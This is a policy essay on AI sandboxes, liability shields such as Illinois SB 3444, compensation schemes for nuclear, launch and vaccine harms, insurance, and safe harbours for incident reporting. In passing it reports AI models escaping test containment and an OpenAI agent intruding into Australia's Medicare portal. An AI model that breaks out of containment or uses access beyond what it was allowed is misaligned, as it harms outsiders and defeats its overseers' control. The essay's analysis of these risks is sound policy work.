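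English law lets learner drivers use public roads despite the risk to others, but it does not reduce their liability. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner to the same standard of care as a competent, experienced driver. Learners also need a supervisor in the car and insurance for injuries to other people. This example supports letting a trial go ahead without outsiders' consent, while keeping their claims intact and making sure that somebody can pay them. The proposed SANDBOX Act expressly protects only consumers' claims, so it gives no express protection to other people who are harmed by a trial they had no say in.

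Under the UK's Civil Aviation Act 1982, people generally can't sue over an ordinary flight above their homes. But if an aircraft or something falling from it causes damage on the ground, they can usually claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A sandbox could similarly relax rules about minor harms while making the company pay for serious injuries to outsiders regardless of fault.

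Both comparisons weaken as the possible harm grows. A learner driver can kill a few people, and insurers can estimate how often this happens from long records. Most pedestrians also benefit from cars and impose similar risks on others when they drive. George Fletcher, an American legal scholar, argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that such mutual risks are fair, but that someone who imposes a much greater risk than they face should compensate the victims, even if they were careful. A frontier developer testing a cyber model imposes this one-sided risk on a hospital in another country.

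### How leaky can a contained test be?

A contained test may be the best use of a delay before launch. A company that keeps a model on isolated computers for a year and tries hard to make it misbehave can find dangers that would otherwise first appear after launch. A regulator that refused all such tests might not make anyone safer, because the company might release the model with less testing or move the work to another country.

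The contained test therefore belongs in the "wait and learn" row of the table, but only if the containment holds. Suppose a dangerous model has some chance of escaping during the year, and every escape causes the full loss. This is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, since OpenAI's incidents did far less damage. The test is worth running as long as the expected loss from escapes is less than the €9 million that waiting is worth.

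| Loss if a dangerous model escapes | Highest chance of escape at which the test is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| €300 million | 30% |
| €3 billion | 3% |
| €30 billion | 0.3% |

Even fairly poor containment is good enough for the €300 million product, which is the best argument for letting such tests proceed. But a 1% chance of escape would make the test worse than having no product at all if the danger is €30 billion. That 1% is the chance of escape over the whole test, which may include a huge number of runs, so a failure rate that looks tiny for one run can be far too high over a year.

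A regulator could ask for structured safety documentation as evidence of containment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that such documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power is hard.

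A written argument can also be wrong, as OpenAI's was in September. Before the dangerous model goes into the containment, an outside team could attack it with a weaker model or human experts, and repeat the attack whenever the company changes the system. A sandbox could safely excuse a company from holding a sales licence during a contained test, because nobody is buying anything. But if it also excused the company from the security rules, it would remove the protection that made the test safer than a launch.

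## What have lawmakers asked for in return for limiting liability for disasters?

AI sandboxes mostly don't limit injured people's claims. In 2026 Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have barred those claims after the worst AI disasters if the developer had published two safety documents and not acted recklessly. Congress had already limited liability for nuclear accidents, rocket launches and vaccine injuries, but it asked those industries for much more in return than published documents.

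### A shield for 100 deaths but not for 99

The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), protects developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model must have caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways:

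- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it

To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it until it released the model. At release, it must also have published a report summarising its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

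The protocol must cover topics such as testing and cybersecurity, but a "high-level summary" of each is enough, and the bill sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that stopped monitoring its model after release would keep the shield unless a court found this reckless. A developer also would not need to publish either document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

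A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. But it could choose to publish a summary instead, which would involve less outside scrutiny than either of these.

Suppose the developer of the cyber model from the Utah example skips a test that any careful company would run, because its engineers believe the model is safe. The model escapes and shuts down hospitals in a dozen states, and 150 people die. Under ordinary law, the families could sue for negligence. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove recklessness, which usually means the developer knew about a serious risk and ignored it. If they could not prove this, they would receive nothing from the developer, because the bill requires no insurance and creates no fund.

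The threshold also means that a developer could owe less for causing more damage. If a developer's carelessness led its model to destroy $900 million of property, it could owe the full amount, but at $1.1 billion it would owe nothing. The developer would therefore have a reason to argue that its model had done more damage than the victims claimed.

The condition about human intervention has a similar effect. If a criminal directed the model through every step of the attack on the hospitals, the harm would probably not be "critical", and the families could still sue for negligence. If the model carried out the attack alone, the shield would apply, even though a developer has more control over what its model does alone than over what a criminal does with it.

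An Illinois statute has limited reach, so an Ohio court might still apply Ohio law to an Ohio patient's death. But Illinois victims would probably have lost their claims, and other states could have copied the bill.

### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

OpenAI testified for the bill. PPC Land, a trade news site, described this as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

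Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported a rival bill on safety plans and incident reports.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are unusual standards for highly dangerous activities. Companies are typically liable for harm from such activities whatever their state of mind, and intent is very hard to prove when AI is involved. Gabriel Weil, who has proposed punitive damages for near-disasters, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

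Both criticisms are convincing. American courts don't yet apply strict liability to frontier AI, so Lior's comparison describes what the law might become. But the bill would have removed even liability for negligence, the ordinary standard for activities such as driving a delivery van.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's "liability safe harbor". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the company said it had supported the bill as a step towards national standards, and that some people had taken its silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept, because the safe harbor was the central provision and most of the rest of the bill described how to qualify for it. The bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

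The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), lists three extended deadlines and no committee vote. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills, and it will lapse when the current legislature ends in January 2027.

### The law Illinois passed instead

Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

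Under the Illinois General Assembly's enacted *Public Act 0538*, a developer that skips the audit, hides a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. As in New York, injured people gain no new right to sue but keep their existing rights.

The audits could still be very useful to a family suing for negligence. An earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, required developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report, including any material departure from the rules.

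Other groups would go much further. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, nearly the reverse of SB 3444.

### How nuclear operators share the bill

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. Congress later replaced the government cover with a pool paid for by the industry, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

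Suppose a reactor accident causes $10 billion of damage to people nearby.

1. The operator's insurer pays the first $500 million, the amount of cover that each large nuclear site must carry.
2. The owners of all the large reactors in the country, about 95 of them, share the remaining $9.5 billion. That is about $100 million for each reactor, including those that had nothing to do with the accident.
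3. The owners pay in instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so the victims may wait more than four years for the last of the money.

Owners can owe at most about $158 million per reactor for one accident, plus a small surcharge. Together with the insurance, this makes about $16 billion available. The operator owes nothing above that amount, and victims bear the remaining loss unless Congress votes to help them. The act commits Congress to consider what is necessary for full compensation but does not guarantee any money.

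In exchange for the cap, operators give up certain defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They can't argue that they were careful or that the victim was careless. The victim must still prove that the accident caused the injury, which is often difficult with cancer. This waiver has never helped anyone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after that accident, and the industry pool has never had to pay.

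In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap. It found that the assured fund, the waived defences and the commitment from Congress gave victims a reasonable substitute for their ordinary claims. SB 3444 would have given victims no such substitute.

Critics say that the cap subsidises nuclear power, since operators do not pay to insure the losses above it. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office used a figure of around $600,000. The cap could easily prove too low. Japan's government expects compensation for the Fukushima accident to exceed ¥9 trillion, or roughly $60 billion, almost four times what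 the American system would provide.

The cap may also make operators less careful. In the $10 billion example, an operator with one reactor would pay about $100 million towards the pool, only 1% of the harm. But it would also lose the reactor, and the pool gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their safety. Fear of stricter regulation probably motivated them at least as much as the pool did.

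### What happens if a rocket falls on a town?

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To set how much insurance the company must buy, the FAA estimates the "maximum probable loss" to the public by considering where debris could fall and how many people live there. It leaves out accidents with a probability below one in ten million. The company must insure itself for that amount or $500 million, whichever is lower.

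Suppose the FAA sets the figure at $200 million and the rocket causes $6 billion of damage in a town. The insurer pays the first $200 million. The government can pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or roughly $4 billion today, but only if Congress approves the money. The company must pay the remaining $1.8 billion or so, because the law does not cap its liability. The government doesn't pay for a company's wilful misconduct.

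The law does not change what victims in the United States must prove, which depends mostly on state law. A 1972 treaty makes the launching country liable for damage on the ground, so a foreign victim's government could claim compensation from the US government without proving fault.

No launch accident has yet led to payments from the government layer. Congress has also set an end date each time it has renewed the promise. The renewal passed in 2015 covered licence applications completed by 30 September 2025.

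The main criticism is that the FAA may miscalculate the first layer. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency still valued each casualty at $3 million, a figure from 1988. At that value, an accident with 100 casualties comes to $300 million. At $10 million per casualty it would come to $1 billion, and the company would have to buy the full $500 million of insurance. An estimate that is too low shifts part of the risk of losses above the company's insurance to taxpayers, which also gives the company less reason to take care.

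### A tax of 75 cents per disease

The strongest historical argument for limiting liability comes from vaccines. In the 1980s, parents sued the makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming it had damaged their children's brains. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Later studies found little support for the parents' claim, but by then the country had come close to losing its supply of the vaccine.

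Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault programme. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. They can pass the tax on to buyers. The money goes into a fund that has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

The parents of an injured child file a claim against the government in a special court. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within the listed time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government can show another cause. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings. It pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. Congress did not link this limit to inflation, so it has lost about two thirds of its value since 1986.

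Dissatisfied parents can reject the award and sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds, such as contamination or a missing warning. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improve their designs as science advances. The tax doesn't encourage safer designs either, since a manufacturer pays the same 75 cents however safe its vaccine is. Critics also say the process has become slow and adversarial. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims had taken several years.

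The programme does not cover Covid-19 vaccines. A 2005 law on public health emergencies protects their makers from liability except for wilful misconduct, and this is the closest American precedent for the standard in SB 3444. Even that law provides a fund for people with serious injuries, although it has compensated very few of them.

| | SB 3444 (not enacted) | Nuclear reactors | Rocket launches | Childhood vaccines |
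|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the first dollar? | Victims | The operator's insurer | The launch company's insurer | A fund that manufacturers finance through a tax |
| Who pays above the limit? | Victims | All reactor owners, up to about $16 billion; then victims, unless Congress acts | The government, if Congress approves; then the company | Victims, for pain and suffering above $250,000 |
| Must victims prove fault? | Yes, and negligence is not enough | Not after an "extraordinary" accident | Depends on state law | No |
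| Who approves the activity first? | Nobody | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FAA | Food and Drug Administration |
| Main criticism | Victims get nothing in return | Hidden subsidy, and a cap far below the worst accidents | Taxpayers carry risk that the FAA may underestimate | Slow claims and little pressure to improve designs |

The approval in the fourth row partly makes up for weaker liability. A launch company can't fly over a city just because it has bought the required insurance, since the FAA will refuse a licence if the expected number of casualties is too high. Under SB 3444, a developer would have written its own protocol, judged its own model and then received the liability shield.

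Dean Ball's proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* is closer to the older bargains. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that volunteer, and in return those developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. This is a better trade than SB 3444 because someone else checks the developer's work. But the certifiers would need to be strict even though joining is voluntary, and a stranger hurt by a customer's misuse would still lose a claim against the developer and get nothing in return.

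### Can insurers price an AI disaster?

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some major insurers have begun excluding AI risks from their policies, while specialist insurers and start-ups fill the gaps.

An insurer sets a price by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size and adding something for costs and uncertainty. Car insurers can estimate both numbers from millions of past accidents. For a frontier model that might cause a $20 billion disaster, one expert may put the annual chance at 0.01% and another at 1%. The fair price of full cover is $2 million a year by the first estimate and $200 million by the second, and no accident record can show which estimate is closer.

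Another difficulty is that many losses could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, and more than 20 would be very rare, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If every hospital uses the same model and one flaw would affect them all, there is a 1% chance each year that the insurer owes $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs 50 times as much in reserve.

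The FAA's method would not work for frontier models either. Physics limits how far a rocket's debris can travel, but nobody can reliably calculate the maximum loss a frontier model could cause.

In 1957 insurers knew very little about reactor accidents, so they offered as much coverage as they could afford to pay out, and Congress added $500 million without a reliable estimate of the risk. Lawmakers could also cap liability for AI without accident records, because a cap gives insurers a known maximum loss. But it doesn't limit what the victims lose. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic that cost $16 trillion, a fund as large as today's nuclear one would pay for 0.1% of the damage.

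The proposals for AI therefore add other sources of money. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that are too large and too closely linked for private insurers. The backstop would be layered, modelled on Price-Anderson, and introduced in stages. The paper also recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems, which would give insurers better information. A backstop alone would make victims more likely to be paid, but it would not solve the judgment-proof problem.

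*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) also proposes joint liability for frontier developers. This would resemble the nuclear pool, but there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If six developers each promised to pay $2.5 billion after a disaster at any of them, the pledges would total $15 billion. But the developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt by then, and the other five might struggle to pay because investors and customers would be abandoning AI at the same time. Reactor owners are more likely to be able to pay, since people still need electricity after an accident.

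A third approach uses catastrophe bonds, which insurers already sell to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover extreme AI risks that traditional insurance can't, and push developers towards tougher safety standards. Suppose investors put $500 million into a trust for three years, and a developer pays them 10% a year. The investors get their money back unless an AI disaster happens in that time, in which case the $500 million goes to the victims, even if the developer is bankrupt. A developer that investors consider safer would also pay less interest. If good safety practices reduced the rate from 10% to 6%, the developer would save $20 million a year.

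The bond pays out no more than investors put in. Investors would need a way to judge whether a developer is safe, and insurers have the same problem when they try to reward careful customers. Investors might also dispute whether an AI model caused a particular disaster, whereas nobody disputes that a hurricane happened. Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical about how far liability and insurance can regulate AI safety.

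Insurance could still work for smaller AI accidents, which would eventually produce a record of losses. For larger ones, compulsory coverage of a few billion dollars would at least guarantee victims some money. But the amount would depend on what insurers and investors were willing to lose, and would be a poor measure of how much damage a model could do.

### Federal drafts in autumn 2026

By the autumn, several members of Congress wanted to extend AI developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This could help those whom most sandbox rules overlook, such as a hospital attacked by a stranger's AI agent.

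On the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. The framework's principles include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and developer accountability, according to Stiffler (2026), *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. About a week earlier, senators from both parties had called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when others misuse the models or the models carry out cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

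An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or missing warnings and, in some cases, sue without proving fault. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a company that only uses an AI system could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is bankrupt, the victim could still pursue the company that used its product.

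The most influential negotiators, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were discussing a "duty of care". Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The government could also block a model's release, and the developer could challenge that in court.

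In mid-September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the draft as also overriding state AI laws, though the negotiators had not yet published a text. The effect on victims would depend on how broadly Congress wrote that override, because most negligence and product liability claims in the United States rest on state law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a federal law should leave those claims alone and that complying with it should not create immunity. If the override also covered ordinary negligence claims, and only the government could enforce the new duty of care, people injured by a frontier model could have fewer rights than they have now.

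## Could relief from penalties make catastrophic accidents less likely?

Relief could prevent disasters if it persuades developers to disclose dangers that regulators would otherwise miss. OpenAI documented its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal after reviewing billions of its own past runs, which outsiders could hardly have done. Developers also see near misses, such as an escape attempt that a safeguard stopped at the last step.

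Fear of penalties may keep developers from reporting near misses. Suppose a developer discovers that a model got out of its test environment for an hour, in breach of a security rule, and harmed nobody. The fine is $60 million, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out without a report. Staying silent costs the developer $12 million on average and reporting costs $60 million, so the developer stays silent, and others with the same weakness never hear about it.

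Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's remedy, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), is for the regulator to charge companies that report a breach slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the fine for a reported breach is $11 million, the developer reports it, and breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before. If the regulator forgives the whole fine, the developer also reports the breach but no longer has a financial reason to spend even $5 million on preventing it.

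The discount has to be bigger if the developer must first search for breaches. Suppose searching old runs costs $2 million and has an even chance of finding a breach. Finding and reporting one saves the developer only $1 million, so it doesn't search. The fine for reported breaches would have to fall below $8 million for the search to pay for itself.

This argument is stronger for near misses, which developers often have no legal duty to report, than for serious incidents that the law already requires them to report, as it does in California. Developers also fear lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator's promise of relief from fines does not prevent.

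### A wrong altitude and a ten-day deadline

American aviation regulators have offered relief from penalties in exchange for information since 1975. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United's warning to its own pilots never reached TWA. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the poor information sharing that a 1974 crash investigation revealed.

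The FAA started the programme and soon asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to level off at 11,000 feet, and the pilot misreads a setting and climbs to 11,400. Nobody is hurt, but the FAA could suspend the pilot's licence. The pilot sends NASA a report. NASA stamps the strip that identifies the pilot, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and removes identifying details from the report. NASA says its analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. They look for hazards that others should know about.

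The FAA can't use the report against the pilot, but it may learn of the climb from radar. It then waives the penalty if the pilot meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
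- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension. That violation counts under the last condition, so a pilot who has used the waiver generally can't use it again for five years.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. The waiver also covers only the FAA's own penalties, not victims' claims. A passenger who broke an arm when the pilot corrected the altitude too sharply could still sue.

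### Do more reports mean fewer crashes?

Relief from penalties does seem to increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and stopped punishing controllers for the mistakes they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. In the United States, pilots and others sent NASA about 400 reports a month in the early years of its reporting program and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Reporting grew even though the FAA had narrowed its waiver of penalties for people who reported in 1979, over objections from the industry. A modest waiver may be enough to encourage reporting, although more air traffic and online forms probably explain part of the increase.

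It is much harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. Deaths on American airlines have fallen enormously since the 1970s, but airlines also adopted better engines, better training and instruments that warn pilots about approaching terrain. The number of reports isn't conclusive either, because an increase might mean that pilots are making more mistakes or admitting more of them. The most direct evidence is that airports and officials corrected particular hazards, such as misleading charts and confusing runway markings, after warnings from NASA. Those corrections probably prevented some accidents, but nobody can say how many.

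### Pilots and AI developers

Aviation produces thousands of small errors a month, enough for analysts to notice when many crews misread the same chart. Only a few companies train frontier models, so analysts would see far fewer events and learn less from patterns. They might still learn a lot from a single report, since several developers may rely on similar test environments.

Removing names would also give little protection, because there are so few AI developers that anyone in the industry could probably guess whose model had broken into a particular company. An AI scheme would therefore have to depend on a legal promise, without the anonymity that aviation can also rely on.

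A pilot can report a safety incident without asking an airline's lawyers, and has a personal reason to seek relief from penalties because an FAA licence suspension may mean losing several weeks' pay. Waiving California's $1 million fine would give a large AI developer very little reason to share information, but a waiver would be a stronger incentive where the fine can be 3% of worldwide turnover. Engineers at AI companies are in a position more like a pilot's, but they probably have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so they would need protection against dismissal.

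NASA's role may be easier to copy. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and can't fine anyone, could receive reports, remove trade secrets and warn other developers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October.

### Protecting researchers and incident reports

A safe harbour is legal protection for people who meet stated conditions. Researchers who red team a model, which means trying to make it misbehave, may break the developer's terms of service or computer crime law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked AI developers to promise not to sue such researchers or close their accounts. BILETA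 (2026), an association of technology law academics, has asked the UK government to protect red teaming of high-risk models.

NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, reports that few commenters discussed safe harbours. A number of them wanted protection for researchers, but some doubted that AI companies should have it for harm connected with their systems. The distinction makes sense because outside researchers gain nothing by hiding a flaw in someone else's model, and protecting them takes very little away from victims. The main danger is that a criminal could pose as a researcher, which would be harder if researchers had to report flaws privately to the developer.

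The closest American precedent for protecting companies' reports is a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. It generally bars regulators from basing enforcement on information they obtained only from a company's report, and it keeps the report out of court. Victims can still sue over the attack and obtain the company's ordinary records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's report that a model had escaped, while still letting people harmed by the escape obtain the logs.

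### A sandbox before strict liability

Jon Truby and co-authors want to combine sandboxes with strict liability. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), they argue that strict liability alone could amount to a ban on systems that are hard to test. Under their proposal, developers would use a sandbox first, and the question of liability would arise after successful testing.

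This order makes sense if the developer learns how large its risks are from the test, but it works badly if the test itself can hurt outsiders. Read literally, the proposal would give less protection to a hospital attacked by a model during the trial than to one attacked after the launch, when the developer should understand the model better. A safer version would apply strict liability to outsiders' injuries from the first day and limit the sandbox's relief to fines.

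In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran objects that sandboxes leave compensation mainly to the participating companies, and proposes a state-backed scheme that would pay victims without proof of fault. The scheme would help people injured by a bankrupt start-up, but the state would need to recover its payments from solvent companies to keep them careful.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted on a sandbox that could relax rules across the economy. The department's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) gives the example of radiation rules that require a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting each scan. The sandbox could let AI interpret scans alone in a supervised pilot.

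The department intended to forbid changes to consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Consumers would keep their claims under consumer law, contract and tort, and the lab could end a pilot at any time. These "red lines" are much stricter than anything in the US SANDBOX Act, but they may conflict with the department's own example. The radiation rules exist to protect patients, so a strict ban on changing safety provisions would seem to rule out the scan pilot. A looser ban would let ministers decide which safety rules are protected. Parliament could avoid the problem by naming the protected rules.

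The lab has since started in a weaker form. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot* reports that it brings regulators together to advise companies, beginning with legal services. In July 2026 the government's guidance *Regulatory sandboxes: what businesses can expect* announced that ministers would use a Regulating for Growth Bill to seek powers to modify or disapply legislation. The government promises in the guidance to maintain "standards and protections" and to allow officials to pause or stop a test, but the guidance does not repeat the list of red lines.

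That list could soon matter for more than medical scans. In October the Treasury announced early work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. An agent with enough access to repair a power company's network could also badly damage it.

### Six conditions for a relief clause

Suppose a regulator is drafting the terms for the cyber model that 200 companies want to test. The clause granting relief should first name the rule it relaxes, such as a requirement to file usage reports every week. This prevents relief meant for paperwork from also covering the duty to secure the model. It also slows the developer, which must return to the regulator whenever another rule gets in its way.

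The relief should apply only to breaches that the developer discloses, because otherwise the developer could get the relief while hiding what went wrong. The deadline for disclosure should perhaps be 72 hours, since software can spread harm faster than a pilot's error can. Under this rule, the regulator will have to read many trivial reports, and a developer that honestly overlooked a breach will still pay the fine. If a product breaks a rule by design, as the mole app does, the developer's application to the sandbox can serve as the disclosure.

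Third parties' claims should stay unchanged, so that outsiders don't bear the losses from an experiment they never joined. The clause could state that courts should treat the waived rule as still in force when they judge whether the company was careless. Third parties would then keep the argument that the company broke a rule, as well as the right to sue. The clause should also forbid the company from limiting its liability by contract. However, fear of lawsuits will still discourage some reports.

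The developer should also prove that it can pay, through insurance, a deposit or a guarantee from its parent company. This prevents a thinly funded company from taking risks at its victims' expense, but it shuts out some useful start-ups. No sum would be certain to cover the worst case for the cyber model, even with an insurance pool added.

The regulator needs the power to stop the test immediately, without first showing that every possible fix has failed, so that harm doesn't grow while the company proposes repairs. False alarms will interrupt useful services, so a hospital that relies on the model should keep a manual alternative ready.

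Finally, relief should not cover breaches that cause specified severe harms, such as a death, a serious injury or the shutdown of a hospital, so that a company can't escape a penalty for a disaster by reporting it promptly. The exclusion should start well below California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, because under that threshold a breach that killed 40 people would still be eligible for relief. A serious drawback of the exclusion is that developers get no reward for reporting the worst events. This matters less in aviation, where a crash is hard to hide, but a developer might be able to hide the theft of a dangerous model. The regulator could reduce the problem by offering relief for warnings that arrive before anyone is hurt and imposing heavy fines for concealment.

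| Condition | US aviation reporting | EU AI Act fine exemption | Utah's Doctronic agreement | UK Growth Lab consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named rule | No, most aviation rules | No, the whole Act | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed breaches only | Yes | No | No | Not specified |
| Outsiders keep their claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mentions only consumers' claims |
| Proof of ability to pay | No | No | Required, but with no set sum | Not specified |
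| Power to stop at once | Yes, under other FAA powers | Only if mitigation is impossible | Yes | Yes |
| Severe harms excluded | Accidents and crimes | No | No | Protects certain rules instead |

### Would regulators have the staff?

A regulator can't set sensible conditions for a test it doesn't understand. The UK consultation acknowledged that some regulators have "skills gaps", and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns that sandboxes take a lot of resources to help a few companies. Only one of the 27 EU member states had a working sandbox when EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline for national sandboxes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

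Regulators may gain more expertise. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills in the US Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Until a regulator has staff with that expertise, it could still collect reports of breaches, which takes less skill than approving a frontier test in advance, but it would not be qualified to waive a security rule.

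### What happened when an airline confessed

Skilled officials can also become too friendly with the companies they supervise. Under a separate FAA programme, an airline avoids fines if it discloses a violation and stops it immediately. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure but let the airline keep flying the aircraft for several more days. Government investigators later blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the FAA office and the airline, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

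AI sandboxes risk the same problem because their officials are supposed to promote innovation as well as limit risk, a tension that Ahern also finds in financial sandboxes. Regulators could divide the work as aviation does, with one body receiving reports and another deciding on penalties. An official outside both bodies, with no role in promoting the sandbox, could have the power to stop a test.

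### Would strict conditions drive developers away?

Developers can refuse to join a sandbox. Ahern argues that companies may find the EU's sandboxes unattractive partly because the sandboxes can't relax legal rules, and The Regulatory Review notes criticism that continued liability for damage could deter developers. Governments also worry about losing access to models. The UK's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned in December 2026 that more rules could make it harder for Britain to use the most advanced American systems, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Reynolds also doubted that domestic legislation could slow the most advanced AI, according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026).

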